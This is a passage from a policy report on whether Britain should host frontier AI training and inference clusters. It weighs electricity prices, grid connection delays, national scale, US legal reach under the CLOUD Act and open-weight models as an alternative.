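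It would work less well for the rest of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their research in the United States, so most of the people with access to a British cluster would log in from American offices. Britain would control the building that held the weights but not the desks, laptops and staff used to reach them, the reverse of its position now. Google DeepMind would fit better because far more of its researchers are in London, but it trains on Google's worldwide infrastructure and is the least likely of the three to rent a British site from another company.

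The lab would also need a reason to accept British inspection, since an ordinary training cluster involves no classified contract. If the Bill passed, a site in Britain would come under the new cyber duties, but those apply to data centres regardless of what they store.

### The case for building in Britain, and the objections

The Treasury's main argument is that Britain cannot rely entirely on computers overseas as AI becomes part of the health service and defence. It also says domestic sites would give Britain more options if computing power ran short worldwide, and it wants six gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. The argument for domestic sites gained some force in June 2026, when the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw a model from foreign users. A copy already running in a British data centre, with no link to its maker, would at least keep working for a while.

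The obvious objection to building clusters in Britain is the cost of electricity, which for industrial users is more than four times the American price, according to The Next Web. The finished Monarch campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year. At an assumed American price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs just under $1 billion, and at four times the price it would cost nearly $3 billion more. Monarch's chips should cost $47 billion, or roughly $9 billion a year if they last five years, so the more expensive electricity would be like paying 30% more for the chips.

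The extra cost might be acceptable for a small site. On the same assumptions, Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips would have cost about $36 million a year more than the same chips in the United States. A government that wanted secure access to a good model could cover that, and the discounts in the AI Growth Zones would reduce it.

Delay may be harder to fix than price. A developer can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but a grid connection takes three to eight years. Requests to connect to the British grid tripled to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for about 75 gigawatts of that. Many of these projects will never happen, but they slow down the ones that might. Clark and colleagues explain that the most important sites will be able to run their own gas turbines or other generators while they wait.

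Scale is a problem even if the Treasury gets what it wants. Britain has about two gigawatts of data centres of every kind, most not designed for AI. OpenAI alone has planned nearly seven gigawatts in the United States, more than Britain's target for the whole country.

American ownership limits what building clusters in Britain can achieve. A lab in California would still own the weights, and an American cloud company might own the machines. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts and investigators can require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to foreigners "wherever located", so a similar order could stop the lab from supporting or updating a copy in Essex. Britain would control the site's physical security, but it would depend on the lab for every new version and on American officials for permission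 to receive it.

In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required the government to publish a strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

A department could avoid much of the problem by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The start-up Doubleword already runs models of this kind on Isambard-AI. No foreign government could switch off a copy the department had already downloaded, and because the weights are public, a site clearance would only have to protect the department's data. But open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.
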